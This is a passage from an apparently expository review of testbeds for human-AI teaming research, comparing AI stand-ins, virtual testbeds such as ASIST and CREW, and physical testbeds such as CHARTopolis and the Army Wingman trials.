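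They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, a statistic unrelated to the coordination score, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two larger models scored 0.60 and 0.58, while the human participants scored 0.07. This result is good for someone who wants expert advice but poor for simulating ordinary participants. If researchers planned a study using simulated people who all reasoned like experts, they would underestimate how much real teams vary and might recruit too few teams.

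Instructions can make the models' behavior more varied. When Justus and Baber told a model that it was risk-averse or risk-seeking, its choices shifted, and they report that the results resembled the variation among people. But researchers then have to know in advance which kinds of people to simulate and in what proportions. For a new kind of team, they often run the experiment to find this out.

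Simulated participants are more useful for rehearsing an experiment. They can reveal that a maze has no exit, that the scoring software fails or that every team reaches the maximum score. Researchers can fix these faults before they pay anyone to take part. The drone program's 120 runs with artificial partners served a similar purpose. The program scored much lower with people, which shows why a rehearsal cannot replace the experiment.

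### Choosing a stand-in

The right stand-in depends on what researchers need to control and how closely the stand-in must match a real AI system. The table compares typical cases.

| Stand-in | Control | Repeatability | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard | Good for scripted behaviour, poor for what the wizard understands | Moderate, because people tire and vary | Cheap to set up, but needs a trained person at every session | Can imitate abilities that do not exist yet, but makes human or scripted errors |
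| Cognitive model | Good, because researchers can inspect and edit each rule | High when the software works | Years of specialist work | Makes real program errors, but has human limits that other AI systems lack |
| Trained agent | Indirect, through the reward and the training partners | High once training ends | Days of computing and a mathematical copy of the task | Makes real program errors, but often cannot converse |
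| Language model | Easy to instruct, but may not obey | High for a saved model, uncertain for a hosted one | Cheap to start, with fees or hardware costs afterwards | Closest to the AI systems many people now use |

It is easy to underestimate how much work a cognitive model takes. The project to test the ACT-R pilot with people ran from September 2011 to March 2016, and work on the program had begun earlier. Firewalls prevented a reliable connection between the Air Force computers in Ohio and the laboratory in Arizona, so the team moved the program to Arizona. The team also had to rewrite the task software, which no longer worked properly on the laboratory's new computers. Few laboratories could justify this much work today just to get a pilot that can exchange messages. A cognitive model is still worth considering when researchers want to know why a teammate made a particular decision, because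 they can trace the rules it used.

A human wizard playing the AI is still a good way to study team skills that current programs lack. A language model suits questions about today's AI, provided the researchers save the model or at least record its version and all its messages. Trained agents suit fast games in which the partners coordinate through movement, such as Overcooked.

Researchers can also use one stand-in to check another. If crews perform better when a wizard volunteers information, researchers could give a language model the same instructions and repeat the experiment with new crews. If the benefit disappears, they should be able to tell from the message logs whether the model failed to volunteer the information or people responded differently when it did.

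## Virtual testbeds compared

A testbed limits which stand-ins for the AI researchers can use. If outside software can't control a player in the game, a hidden person has to play the AI's part. If players can send only a few fixed messages, a language model's fluency is wasted. Virtual testbeds also differ in how much people depend on one another and in what the software records.

The table compares six virtual testbeds. Saturn+ and Dragon belong to Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency.

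| Testbed | Task | Roles | Dependence | Agents | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World for Teams | Deliver coloured blocks in a set order | Two or more players with much the same job | Optional | Programs can be players | Timed actions, deliveries, messages, idle time |
| CHAOPT | Cook and serve meals against the clock | Up to four cooks who switch jobs | Grows with each level | None, so a wizard plays | Little beyond the game's score |
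| ASIST Saturn+ | Rescue victims from a collapsed building | Medic, engineer and transporter | Required for the most valuable victims | Advisors only | Game events, video, speech, surveys |
| ASIST Dragon | Dispose of bombs | Three players with the same job | Optional, and affected by which tools they buy | Advisors only | Game events, chat, advice, surveys |
| CREW | Bowling, treasure hunting, hide-and-seek | People play, give feedback or host | Depends on the game | Programs that learn | Game data, speech, gaze, brain and heart activity |
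| Escape Room | Collect keys and open locks | One person directs several robots | Required | Simulated robots | Busy robots, attention to each, time they work alone |

### Blocks World for Teams

Researchers in the Netherlands and Florida published Blocks World for Teams in 2009. Each player steers a robot between rooms that contain coloured blocks, and the team has to deliver blocks to a drop zone in a set order as quickly as possible. Players see a room's contents only while their own robot is inside, so each player learns block locations that would save the others time.

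One player could probably finish the basic version alone, as Asiala and colleagues point out, so people can also keep that knowledge to themselves. Researchers can therefore use the game to study whether people choose to consult an agent when they could manage without it, which they couldn't learn from a task that forces people to ask.

Players choose their messages from a fixed list and send them to one teammate or to everyone. A program can interpret every message, so researchers can study what an agent should say without dealing with the misspellings and abbreviations that caused problems for the drone pilot. The fixed list also prevents players from proposing a plan that the designers did not foresee.

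Programmers write the agents in GOAL, a language for describing an agent's beliefs and goals, and connect them through a standard interface. The log records the time of every action. For each player, it also records the number of correct and incorrect deliveries, messages and rooms entered, and the total time spent standing still. A player who stands still may be waiting for a teammate or just reading the screen, and the log does not show which.

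### CHAOPT and the limits of a commercial game

CHAOPT, described in 2020, uses the video game *Overcooked! 2* unmodified. Up to four players prepare meals under time pressure and lose points for wrong or late orders. Players must rely more on one another in later levels.

Unlike Overcooked-AI, the game doesn't accept outside agents, so CHAOPT needs a wizard. In one study, a member of the research team played from another room, posing as a person in one condition and as an autonomous agent in another. Using the same player for both keeps the partner's skill roughly equal. But the game is too fast to script move by move, so the wizard may play differently when posing as an agent.

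To find out who passed what to whom, researchers probably have to watch recordings and count. They also cannot write a new level or make a stove fail at a planned moment. But they get a polished and engaging game for the price of a copy. Asiala and colleagues note that other researchers have praised it for producing realistic levels of chaos and confusion.

### The ASIST testbeds

The ASIST programme aimed to develop agents that would first infer and predict people's knowledge, intentions and actions, and later also intervene to improve their teamwork. *Building a Synthetic Task Environment to Support Artificial Social Intelligence Research* (Corral, Tatapudi et al., 2021) describes an early search and rescue task that the programme's researchers built in *Minecraft*.

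Suppose one player marks a room as dangerous, and a teammate who was elsewhere at the time walks towards it. A good agent would infer that the teammate has not seen the mark and warn them. An agent that tracked only positions would have to warn everyone who came near the room, including the player who marked it, and people might soon ignore its warnings.

Saturn+ is a later version of the search. Three people have two 17-minute missions to rescue victims from a collapsed building. The medic stabilises victims and knows what injuries they have. The engineer clears rubble and knows which rooms could trap a player. The transporter carries victims fastest and can tell from the doorway whether a room contains any. Each victim has to go to the safe zone for their type of injury, which the transporter needs to learn from the medic.

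A victim with minor or moderate injuries is worth 10 points and a critically injured one is worth 50, but the medic needs another player's help to wake a critically injured victim. The scoring therefore rewards players for interrupting their separate work to meet. Researchers can disrupt a mission by bringing down more rubble or cutting off the signal for the players' maps.

Every part of the software publishes events on a shared channel. Small analysis programs turn these events into measures, such as the delay between finding and rescuing a victim, or the share of time players spend on their own role's work. The artificial advisors read the same channel, so researchers can check what information was available to an advisor when it gave advice.

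ASIST's third study used Saturn+ with 113 teams. Each team had three human players and at most one of the six artificial advisors that the programme had produced. A human could also act as the advisor. The researchers recorded video, speech, game events and survey answers, and made the data public. Asiala and colleagues describe this design but give no results.

A comparison of so many advisors would be fairly weak, even with 113 teams. If the researchers divided the teams evenly among the six programs, a human advisor and no advisor, each group would have about 14 teams. An advisor would then have to raise scores by roughly one standard deviation or more for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

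Dragon's designers tried to make larger studies easier. Players join an online waiting room, the software groups them into teams of three, and servers run the sessions day and night without an experimenter. The teams survey an area, plan, buy tools and dispose of bombs. Their purchases affect how much they need one another. For example, if only one player buys the tool for one type of bomb, the others have to call that player over. Players answer the advisor by choosing from set responses, which makes it easy to count how often they accept its advice.

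In both testbeds, the agents advise but do not play. Three people could finish a mission without them, so by the test of mutual dependence they are more like the program that suggests dog breeds than the drone pilot. Other researchers have written agents that can play *Minecraft*, and Asiala and colleagues believe these could join the teams, but this would take substantial programming.

*Minecraft* can be a useful testbed even without an advanced agent. *A Minecraft Based Simulated Task Environment for Human AI Teaming* (Amresh, Cooke and Fouse, 2023) uses a simple rule-based AI and recommends the game as a cheap way to explore a question before investing heavily in real-world trials.

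### CREW

Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) built CREW at Duke University to serve both people who study human teams and people who write AI algorithms. They argue that existing platforms often serve only one of these groups, and that most earlier platforms offer only one task and record only what happens in the game. CREW comes with a bowling game, a treasure hunt in a maze and two versions of hide-and-seek. Researchers can add other tasks using Unity, a widely used game engine.

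In CREW, a person can control a player, host the session, or watch an agent and give it feedback. According to Duke University's *A Launch Pad for Human-AI Teaming*, people give feedback by moving a mouse pointer over a sliding scale while the agent acts, instead of choosing "good", "bad" or "neutral". CREW can also record speech, eye movements, pupil size, brain activity and heartbeat, synchronised with the agent's observations and actions. A researcher could use this to check whether someone who praised a bad move had looked at the obstacle the agent hit.

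Zhang and colleagues tested CREW with 50 people. Each participant spent ten minutes on six tests of cognitive skills, including reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes. They then trained an agent in three games, with five minutes for bowling and ten each for the treasure hunt and one-on-one hide-and-seek. The agent used a version of Deep TAMER, a 2018 method in which a program learns to predict a person's feedback and chooses actions for which it predicts approval. Its developers had tested the original on only nine people and one game. Zhang and colleagues compared these agents with others that learned from the game's own rewards.

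For the 15 people with the best test scores, human feedback worked well in the simpler games. In bowling, their agents scored about 10 points more on average than agents that learned without feedback for the same time. In the treasure hunt, their agents learned faster. In hide-and-seek, they did about as well as the agents without feedback, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method has difficulty with more complex tasks.

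People with higher test scores also tended to train better agents, most clearly in the treasure hunt. Duke University overstates this finding by saying that cognitive skills influence how well people work with an agent, because the study found only correlations. Zhang and colleagues left out one test, on which most people did equally well, and compared scores on the other five with results in three games. Even if nothing were related, 15 comparisons would have roughly an even chance of producing at least one significant result. They report four, which is more than chance would usually produce, but any one of them could still be a fluke. They decline to draw a general conclusion.

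In the study, a person teaches an agent but never plays, and nobody has to coordinate with anyone else during the game. The study shows that CREW can handle many participants quickly, since the researchers ran sessions in parallel and finished all 50 within a week. But they did not test CREW's features for teams of several people and agents.

The gap that CREW fills is also narrower than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They say most studies of human-AI teaming have had fewer than ten participants. This may be true of studies in which people train agents, but the drone experiments had dozens each, and ASIST's third study had 339. They also call Overcooked-AI closed-source, although its code is public. CREW is more distinctive in recording participants' physiological signals together with the agent's learning.

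### Escape Room

Some researchers want to know how many agents one person can work with, a number called the fan-out. A simple way to estimate it uses how long the person has to spend with an agent and how long the agent can then work alone. If each robot needs 10 seconds of attention and then works alone for 50, it needs attention once every 60 seconds, so one person can keep six robots busy. To test such estimates, researchers have to measure both times.

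Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025), in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, looked for a simulation that could do this. They also wanted the person to own the problem and devise the strategy, instead of just handing out jobs or rescuing stuck robots. Of the 17 earlier simulations they list, only three appeared to be available and open source. None of those three measured how the team performed as the number of agents grew, so they built their own.

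In Escape Room, a person sends robots around a map to collect keys and open locks before time runs out. Some locks hide more keys. The person and the robots depend on each other because only the robots can carry keys and only the person can decide what to do. A person who uses only one robot will run out of time.

The designers limit what players can see so that the software can record how long they attend to each robot. In the first version, players deal with one robot at a time and estimate how long it will work alone. The overview shows where the other robots should be according to those estimates, not their actual positions. A real control room would probably show all the robots at once, but then researchers could not tell which one the operator was thinking about.

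The second version has more capable agents that find their way around walls and traffic, accept a list of tasks and send a message when something goes wrong. This makes the testbed more realistic but measurement harder. If a player interrupts an agent, the software has to estimate how much longer the agent could have continued alone, which is difficult because traffic may have forced it to take a longer route.

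Both versions count how many robots are active, regardless of what they are doing. A robot carrying the wrong key across the map counts the same as one opening the final lock. Researchers also need to look at the team's results, or they may conclude that a person is managing eight robots well when several are doing useless work.

### Vertical Farm

Li, Hammad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vertical Farm* that researchers cannot easily compare or generalise results because the field is split across so many testbeds. They present a cooperative farming simulator intended to support many kinds of research, provide standard benchmarks and capture the complexity of real teams.

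Researchers can combine the testbed's parts in different ways and change the team's structure and roles. For example, a team might negotiate who does which job in one experiment, while a person and an agent might take turns leading in another. The design also gives people and agents complementary strengths.

The goals of a standard benchmark and a flexible testbed conflict to some extent, because a benchmark requires different laboratories to run the same task, while a flexible testbed is designed for each of them to change it. Li and colleagues can achieve both only if some version of the farm stays fixed.

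### The Sonalysts comparison

Sonalysts, the company where Asiala and McCarthy worked, planned to build a testbed in 2023 for its own research on military teams. Asiala and colleagues first invited 19 researchers to answer questions about what they would want in a testbed, and 11 answered at least some. To the company's surprise, several said that suitable open-source testbeds already existed, so it looked for one.

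Its team described what it needed along the three dimensions. It wanted high interdependence and at least moderately sophisticated agents, and cared less about close relevance to one particular job.

To compare testbeds in more detail, Asiala and colleagues compiled 289 entries from the survey answers and their own list of possible features. They sorted the entries into more than a hundred categories, dropped those with little support and merged others, which left 23 features. They grouped these features under eight criteria.

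The team gave each criterion a weight of 1, 2 or 3, based on how strongly people had agreed that its features were important, how often those features came up in written answers, and the company's own priorities. Implementation, meaning cost and speed, initially got a weight of only 1. The team raised it to 3 because the survey had not asked about cost or speed and the company was paying for the project.

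Two members of the team rated 11 testbeds, including Blocks World for Teams, from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and discussed any ratings that differed by more than two points. They multiplied each rating by the criterion's weight and added up the results to give each testbed a score out of 150.

| Criterion | Weight | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and performance measures | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
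| Implementation | 3 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 7 × 3 = 21 |
| Team size, roles and communication | 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Scenario authoring | 2 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Task features | 2 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Data processing | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| System architecture | 1 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Agents | 1 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 78 |

Both raters liked how easily researchers could use the game and add agents to it. They gave it low marks for data collection because the log covers a fixed set of measures. They disagreed most about whether the players on a team had different roles. The first rater saw no difference, while the second saw a slight one between finding blocks and moving them.

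*Neverwinter Nights* and *Black Horizon* also scored highly. *Neverwinter Nights* is a commercial role-playing game that researchers had already adapted to study teams. In a NATO project, teams of four searched a virtual city for hidden weapons while trying to keep its inhabitants' goodwill. *Black Horizon* is a satellite-manoeuvring game that Sonalysts developed itself.

The table gives the published scores. The last column shows them recalculated with the original weight of 1 for implementation, which lowers the maximum score to 130.

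| Testbed | First rater | Second rater | Average | Average with implementation at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIST Dragon | 101 | 101 | 101 | 86 |
| *Neverwinter Nights* | 94 | 106 | 100 | 88 |
| ASIST Saturn+ | 87 | 95 | 91 | 78 |
| Blocks World for Teams | 85 | 78 | 81.5 | 66.5 |
| *Black Horizon* | 75 | 85 | 80 | 66 |
| Salad-making game | 62 | 66 | 64 | 56 |
| Overcooked-AI | 59 | 59 | 59 | 49 |
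| Apple juice game | 51 | 52 | 51.5 | 39.5 |
| Sushi-making game | 48 | 35 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Ingredient-gathering game | 35 | 36 | 35.5 | 25.5 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 36 | 27 | 31.5 | 30.5 |

The top five became the candidates. The team soon dropped *Black Horizon* because its players compete rather than cooperate. It also decided to borrow ideas from Blocks World for Teams but not use the software. The game's developers had stopped supporting it, and most of them had worked outside the United States, which could make it difficult to certify for defence work.

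### How far to trust the ranking

Which testbed comes first depends on the weights. With implementation weighted at 3, Dragon beats *Neverwinter Nights* by one point, but with the formula's original weight it loses by two. Under either weight, the first rater preferred Dragon and the second preferred *Neverwinter Nights*, so the scores are much more useful for making a shortlist than for picking a winner.

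A different laboratory might want to study programs as players and so raise the weight for agents from 1 to 3. The average would then rise to 97.5 for Blocks World for Teams and 101 for Saturn+. The gap between them would shrink from 9.5 points to 3.5, because Blocks World for Teams already lets agents play.

The criteria also fit the team's stated aims poorly. The team thought interdependence was probably the most important dimension, but it is only one of seven task features in the scoring, which together carry 2 of the 15 units of weight. If the raters counted the seven equally, interdependence would account for about 2% of the total. The company ranked interdependence 22nd among its 23 priorities.

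A weighted sum can also hide a failure that should rule a testbed out, because high marks on other criteria offset it. *Black Horizon* made the shortlist even though it is not a team game. Sonalysts also wanted teams of at least four, but both ASIST testbeds have three players, or four if the advisor counts. Researchers could instead remove every testbed that lacks something essential and then score the rest. If Sonalysts had required at least four players, Dragon and Saturn+ would have dropped out, leaving *Neverwinter Nights* well ahead of Blocks World for Teams.

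The ratings for Dragon are less certain than its two identical totals suggest. The comparison appeared in June 2023, and Dragon was due to launch that autumn, so the raters were judging planned features. The comparison's third author, Lixiao Huang, had also worked on the ASIST testbeds, and Sonalysts was rating its own game. The published reasons for each rating let readers check for favouritism and include frank criticism of these testbeds, but ratings by outsiders who had used all 11 would be more convincing.

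### New testbeds or shared ones

After its search, the company still had three options: use *Neverwinter Nights*, use the ASIST testbeds, or build a new testbed inspired by ASIST and Blocks World for Teams. Researchers in the field disagree about whether it is generally better to build a testbed or use an existing one.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2025) argues for fewer testbeds, shared by more laboratories. It cites a 2024 review which found that most testbeds had been used in only one or two studies. The designs ranged from flat grids to virtual reality, and the teams differed in size, leadership and communication. When studies on different testbeds disagree, it is hard to tell whether the agent, the team or the game caused the difference.

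Verhagen and colleagues give the example of a simulated warehouse in which a robot makes mistakes and then tries to regain people's trust. Researchers can make the robot right 100% or 70% of the time and give it a human or mechanical appearance. After a mistake, it can apologise, deny the fault, promise to improve, explain or do nothing. These settings give 20 combinations in the same warehouse. Two other studies of trust used a 3D shooting game and a 2D rescue task, and Verhagen and colleagues say the results would have been easier to compare if both studies had used the same testbed.

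Even this testbed is less flexible than they would like, since the robot communicates only by sound and its mistakes show incompetence but never bad faith. They want researchers to be able to replace whole components, such as the task, the machine or the team structure. They also propose a common platform with a library of team designs and a standard form for describing each study.

Sharing testbeds would also save work. Each new testbed needs its own software, training materials and measures, and takes time to learn, before researchers can start on their real question. Much of that work is later lost. Asiala and colleagues considered six testbeds that researchers had built from scratch, and only Blocks World for Teams was available and suitable enough to evaluate. One of the others, a 3D successor to that game, had no public code.

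The case for building new testbeds is that existing ones often cannot answer a researcher's question. Perkins and colleagues agree that researchers should ideally reuse the same simulation, and complain that this rarely happens. But for Escape Room, they needed to know which robot a person was attending to, which would have been impossible in a testbed that showed all the robots at once. Marc Steinberg of the US Office of Naval Research similarly told Asiala and colleagues that there were many "low end" testbeds but few that could support good research.

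A shared testbed also needs someone to maintain it. The ASIST testbeds run on an old version of *Minecraft* because Microsoft had used that version for its own research software. DARPA planned to provide extensive technical support for Dragon only in 2024 and 2025. Once the funding ends, a laboratory that relies on someone else's testbed may have to repair it alone, which may be harder than maintaining a simple game of its own.

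If everyone used the same game, there would also be a scientific risk that researchers could mistake knowledge about that game for knowledge about teams. Getting the same result in two quite different tasks is better evidence that it applies widely than getting it twice in one task.

Some design questions may not need a testbed at first. Langley and MacLellan, in *Abstract Models of Human-AI Teams*, suggest modelling a team as a series of steps, each with a duration and a chance of success. In their example, three agents must all reach a tower before any can continue. If each has an independent 90% chance of reaching it, the team succeeds about 73% of the time. Such a model takes little effort to build, and researchers could use it to rule out poor ways of dividing the work. But they have to supply the probabilities, and the approach does not yet cover teams whose members communicate.

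Sharing a testbed makes the most sense for popular topics such as trust, where many groups are asking similar questions. Building a new one is best justified when researchers can name a measurement that no available testbed can provide, as with CREW and Escape Room. Wanting a more unified field is a weaker reason, because every new unified testbed adds to the number that researchers have to choose from.

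Two laboratories that use the same modular testbed but change the task, the agent and the team may run experiments as different as if they had used separate games. To make their results comparable, both need to run at least one unchanged scenario before their own experiments. If their results on that scenario match, a later difference is more likely to come from what they changed.

Laboratories that build their own testbeds can do something similar by repeating a known experiment in them. In Escape Room, for instance, researchers could compare robots that report problems immediately with robots that wait for the player to ask. If players worked less efficiently with the robots that wait, as the drone crews did with a pilot that volunteered little information, the finding would no longer depend on a single task.

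## Physical testbeds

A physical testbed puts real machines in a real space, where things can happen that no programmer planned. Glare can blind a camera, a wheel can slip, and a radio link can drop out for a few seconds. In a virtual testbed, software generates every obstacle, fault and sensor reading. People and robots sharing a physical space can also get in one another's way, and a collision may injure someone.

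These events are worth the extra trouble if they change what researchers learn about a team. In the drone task, for example, a display fails only when an experimenter makes it fail. With a real aircraft, the crew might also have to work out whether the program, a faulty sensor or the weather caused an odd reading.

### Real-world uncertainty

The National Academies committee considers simulation generally suitable for basic research, but wants tests to come closer to real conditions as the questions become more applied. On this view, a laboratory could use the simulated drone to study whether crews benefit when a teammate volunteers information, but it would need real rubble to test whether a particular search robot was ready for rescue work.

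Some tasks are hard largely for physical reasons. Texas A&M University System's *Air Ground Teamed Autonomy* describes a proving ground for teams of robots that can, among other things, land aircraft on ground vehicles. Wind and bumps cause much of the difficulty in such a landing, so a simulation without them would be a poor test.

The committee also warns that a testbed without real-world uncertainty will miss "a critical element of research". It attributes this uncertainty to people's behaviour, the environment and the AI's blind spots. Its example of a blind spot is a Tesla that mistook the moon for a traffic light. A driving simulator would reproduce this mistake only if its designers had included a moon realistic enough to confuse the same vision software. They would have had little reason to do so before a car made the mistake on a road.

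The committee argues that an AI's blind spots and a person's inattention can be deadly in combination, and cites fatal crashes in which Teslas hit a lorry or a barrier. Testing the software alone would not show how long a driver takes to notice that it has failed.

However, a physical testbed does not automatically contain this uncertainty. A model town under steady ceiling lights has no moon, rain or low sun. Research Objective 10-7 calls for real-world data, which does not always require real machines, because researchers can feed recordings from real cameras into a simulation. The committee's argument best supports exposing AI to conditions that its designers did not choose.

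### Cost, repetition and numbers

Physical trials usually cost more than virtual ones, are harder to repeat and involve fewer teams, so Amresh and colleagues recommend exploring a question in *Minecraft* first. Software can return every crew to the same starting point in seconds. With real vehicles, somebody has to drive them back, refuel them and repair any damage. By then the light may have changed, and the second crew may find fewer targets because the sun is in its cameras.

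Studies in physical testbeds can have far fewer teams than studies in synthetic environments. The third ASIST study had 113 teams, while an Army exercise with a real robotic vehicle had two crews. However realistic the exercise, researchers could not estimate a modest difference between two team arrangements from one crew in each.

But researchers don't always need many teams. If one crew drives a robot into mud because its camera makes soft ground look firm, the designers learn that this can happen. They would need more crews to learn how often it happens or whether a new display prevents it. A few physical trials are therefore useful for discovering problems, while virtual experiments are usually better for comparing solutions, provided the simulation reproduces the problem.

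### CHARTopolis

CHARTopolis is Arizona State University's model town, where driverless robot cars share the roads with cars that people drive remotely. The project's page, *CHARTOPOLIS*, gives the example of a driverless car that slows down when a traffic light turns yellow, while the driver behind speeds up and hits it. In a model town, researchers can study such encounters without hurting anyone.

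Drivers who merely share a road have to predict one another's behaviour, which is an important part of teamwork. They are not a team, however, because they have no common task.

In an early version, the cars used camera images to follow lanes, obey traffic signals and avoid collisions. A person could also drive a car with a joystick while watching video from it. The university's page lists one result, a 2018 thesis that compared how a miniature self-driving car and a human drove. Such a comparison can show which drives better, but not how a person reacts when the car ahead brakes unexpectedly.

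By 2022, the project had built three versions of its hardware, along with a remote-driving station and a matching virtual town in the driving simulator CARLA. *CHARTOPOLIS* (2022) presents the testbed as a place where engineers can work with psychologists, anthropologists, ethicists and artists. Experiments with participants were still only planned, so the project had no findings yet about how people and driverless cars interact.

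Comparing the physical town with its virtual copy could help researchers find out what the physical cars add. If drivers brake later for the same yellow light in the physical town, the cause may be its blurred video or the delay between the controls and the car. Researchers could test this by adding the same blur and delay to the virtual town and seeing whether the difference disappears.

Neither town can reproduce the danger of a real road, so a person at a driving station may take risks that they would avoid in a full-sized car. The University of Delaware's *UD Prof. Andreas Malikopoulos’ ‘Scaled Smart City’ bridges the gap* describes a similar model city, with 50 robot cars and 10 small aircraft in an area 20 feet square. Malikopoulos values it because researchers can study people's unexpected behaviour there without safety concerns, but the lack of danger may also change that behaviour.

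### Measures for a future combat crew

Arizona State also worked with the US Army on crews for its next generation of combat vehicles. In a 2020 report, Lixiao Huang, Cooke and colleagues considered a crew of seven who ride in one vehicle and control two robotic ones. Two people operate each vehicle, and the seventh may command the group.

The people driving a robotic vehicle sit inside a different vehicle that is also moving, so they feel their own vehicle's motion while watching the robot's terrain on a screen. A desktop simulation can easily leave out this mismatch. Noise and vibration can also make it harder for the drivers to talk.

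The researchers had no such vehicles and no experienced crews to study. They reviewed military documents, interviewed two Army majors and listed the tasks involved in advancing to find an enemy. They ran no simulated or physical experiments at this stage, but they proposed measures to test in later ones, including those in the table.

| Measure | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Missing information | What someone did not know when a task failed, and who or what should have told them |
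| Trust network | Which members trust which others, including the machines |
| Pushing and pulling | How often members send information before anyone asks for it |
| Checking | How often an operator looks at a machine's status, compared with an experienced user who trusts it |
| Workload | How busy each member is, and how many people each radio message occupies |
| Resilience | How quickly the crew reorganises after a disruption |

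The measure of missing information starts from a failure and works backwards. If a robotic vehicle got stuck in mud, the researchers would use interviews, screen recordings and software logs to find out why. They might learn that the gunner had noticed something like mud but was unsure, and so warned the driver too late. A designer could then make it easier to pass on an uncertain warning. The report acknowledges that this method neglects cases of good awareness. Unless researchers also examine successful tasks, they cannot tell whether late warnings cause failures or are common on every mission.

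The trust network would show whether one person's distrust of a robot spreads to others, but it requires a lot of data. If each of the seven people judges six colleagues and two robotic vehicles, there are 56 judgements, and any of them may change during a mission. The researchers therefore want to infer trust from behaviour as well as from questionnaires. For example, they suggest that members who trust one another will volunteer more information. This needs testing, because people might also volunteer information when they doubt that a teammate will think to ask for it.

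For resilience, the report borrows the formula

R = (i − r) / t × 100.

Here r is the time the crew takes to recognise that it must change how it works, i is the time by which it has made the change, and t is the length of the whole event. The report states that a smaller R indicates greater resilience, but treats a larger R as better in a table of invented data.

The text's reading makes more sense, since a smaller R means a shorter gap between recognising the problem and fixing it. But the formula can give a better score to a crew that notices the problem late. Suppose a disruption lasts 200 seconds, and recognition and adaptation are both timed from its start. One crew recognises the problem at 60 seconds and adapts by 100, which gives an R of 20. Another recognises it at 10 seconds and adapts by 70, which gives an R of 30. The first crew has the better score, although the second adapted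 30 seconds sooner. Researchers should report the time to recognise the problem separately.

The researchers illustrated some measures with recordings from the Army's Wingman programme, which used a real robotic vehicle. They analysed how predictably team members took turns to speak, but warned that the data did not support any conclusions because key information was missing and the trials did not match.

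They also assessed seven possible testbeds for the next stage. The most authentic, an Army laboratory, was extremely difficult to access, and the Wingman system was difficult to access too. The two options they rated promising, *Minecraft* and a customised physical environment with Pheeno cars, were both easy to access. Pheeno cars are the cheap modular robots that Cooke had planned to use in CHARTopolis. The choice was not final, but it shows that access can matter more than realism.

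### From a simulator to a gunnery range

The Wingman exercise took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in October 2018. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2019), in *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)*, describe one crew of soldiers and one of Marines, the first service members to operate the system. Each crew rode in a military truck and controlled a second, unmanned truck that was armed. An engineer drove the crew's truck, and the service members filled the other four positions. Software could detect possible targets and keep the gun pointed at one the gunner selected. The commander authorised firing, and the gunner pulled the trigger.

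The crews first trained at tabletop consoles that ran the same software as the vehicles. The virtual landscape copied the terrain and targets of a gunnery range in Michigan. Over four days, each crew then completed four runs without ammunition, one with blanks and two with live ammunition on the real range. Even this physical trial was only partly realistic, because the crews fired live ammunition only while stationary.

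Using the same software in both settings makes problems easier to trace. If a crew coordinates well at the consoles but badly on the range, the cause is more likely to be something the simulation lacked, such as network delays, real terrain or fear of an accident. The exercise was designed to collect the crews' opinions of the training, displays and vehicles, not to compare their performance in the two settings. The report also lists problems the crews encountered on the range.

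In another experiment, the Army modified Bradley fighting vehicles and M113 troop carriers to represent crewed and robotic vehicles it had not yet built, according to AFCEA, a defence electronics association. The Army also ran a five-day virtual experiment with 30 soldiers. One aim was to learn which technologies mattered most for the robotic vehicles, according to Army Technology.

CSET's *Soldiers getting constant practice with new robotic vehicles* recounts that Major General Ross Coffman, who led the vehicle programme, defended the physical trials on the grounds that "soldiers must touch the equipment". In October 2021, Defense One's *US Army to Stage Largest Robot Tank Experiment Ever* reported a plan to test an entire company of uncrewed vehicles in a simulated battle the following year.

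### A room that responds to speech and gestures

A physical testbed can be a room rather than a set of vehicles. *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (Wong, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes Show & Tell, a prototype room for the US Navy. People use gestures and speech to work with information on the room's displays. Depth cameras, which measure distance, follow the gestures, and ceiling microphones pick up the spoken commands. The Navy envisions such rooms as emergency operations centres and command rooms.

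People talking in a room create difficulties that would not appear if they typed messages. Two officers may speak at once, or one may point at a map while talking to a colleague, and the system has to determine whether either is giving it a command. The system is closer to a tool than a teammate, but an artificial teammate in the same room would also have to work out who was talking to whom.

The Navy had built the prototype but had not yet run the experiments it planned. Wong and colleagues explain why realistic experiments are difficult. Participants can easily solve a scenario that is too simple, but realistic planning could take weeks. Using real locations may involve secret information, and there are too few suitable sailors.

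The researchers propose running experiments with students, Navy civilians and active-duty sailors almost in parallel. Students would provide a large sample, and sailors would check the most promising strategies. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but if the sailors test only what worked with students, the researchers will miss strategies that depend on experience.

### Mixing real and simulated parts

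A mixed design can keep the physical difficulties that matter to a study and simulate the rest. For example, a hidden person can control a real robot, as in experiments with the humanoid robot Pepper, so that participants share a space with a real machine even though no program yet exists that could run it. In CHARTopolis, a hidden person could drive a car that participants believed to be driverless. This driver should see only the video available to the car's software, not the whole town.

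Researchers can also combine real vehicles with computer-generated elements, which is called mixed reality. The customised testbed with Pheeno cars was to use this approach. For instance, small cars could move around a model landscape while software added enemy vehicles to the operators' screens. The crew would face real wheel slip and camera noise, and researchers could still make the enemy appear at the same moment for everyone. But the software would have to track the cars accurately, or an enemy that should be behind a wall might appear in front of it.

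### Disaster exercises as living laboratories

The National Academies committee suggests getting realistic conditions a different way, by using "living labs" in disaster management to stand in for multi-domain operations, in which military forces coordinate on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere. In a living lab, researchers study people where they work. Like multi-domain operations, disaster response can involve several organisations, ground vehicles and aircraft, with little time and incomplete information. Wong and colleagues also chose disaster relief for one of their scenarios because they could base it on public information.

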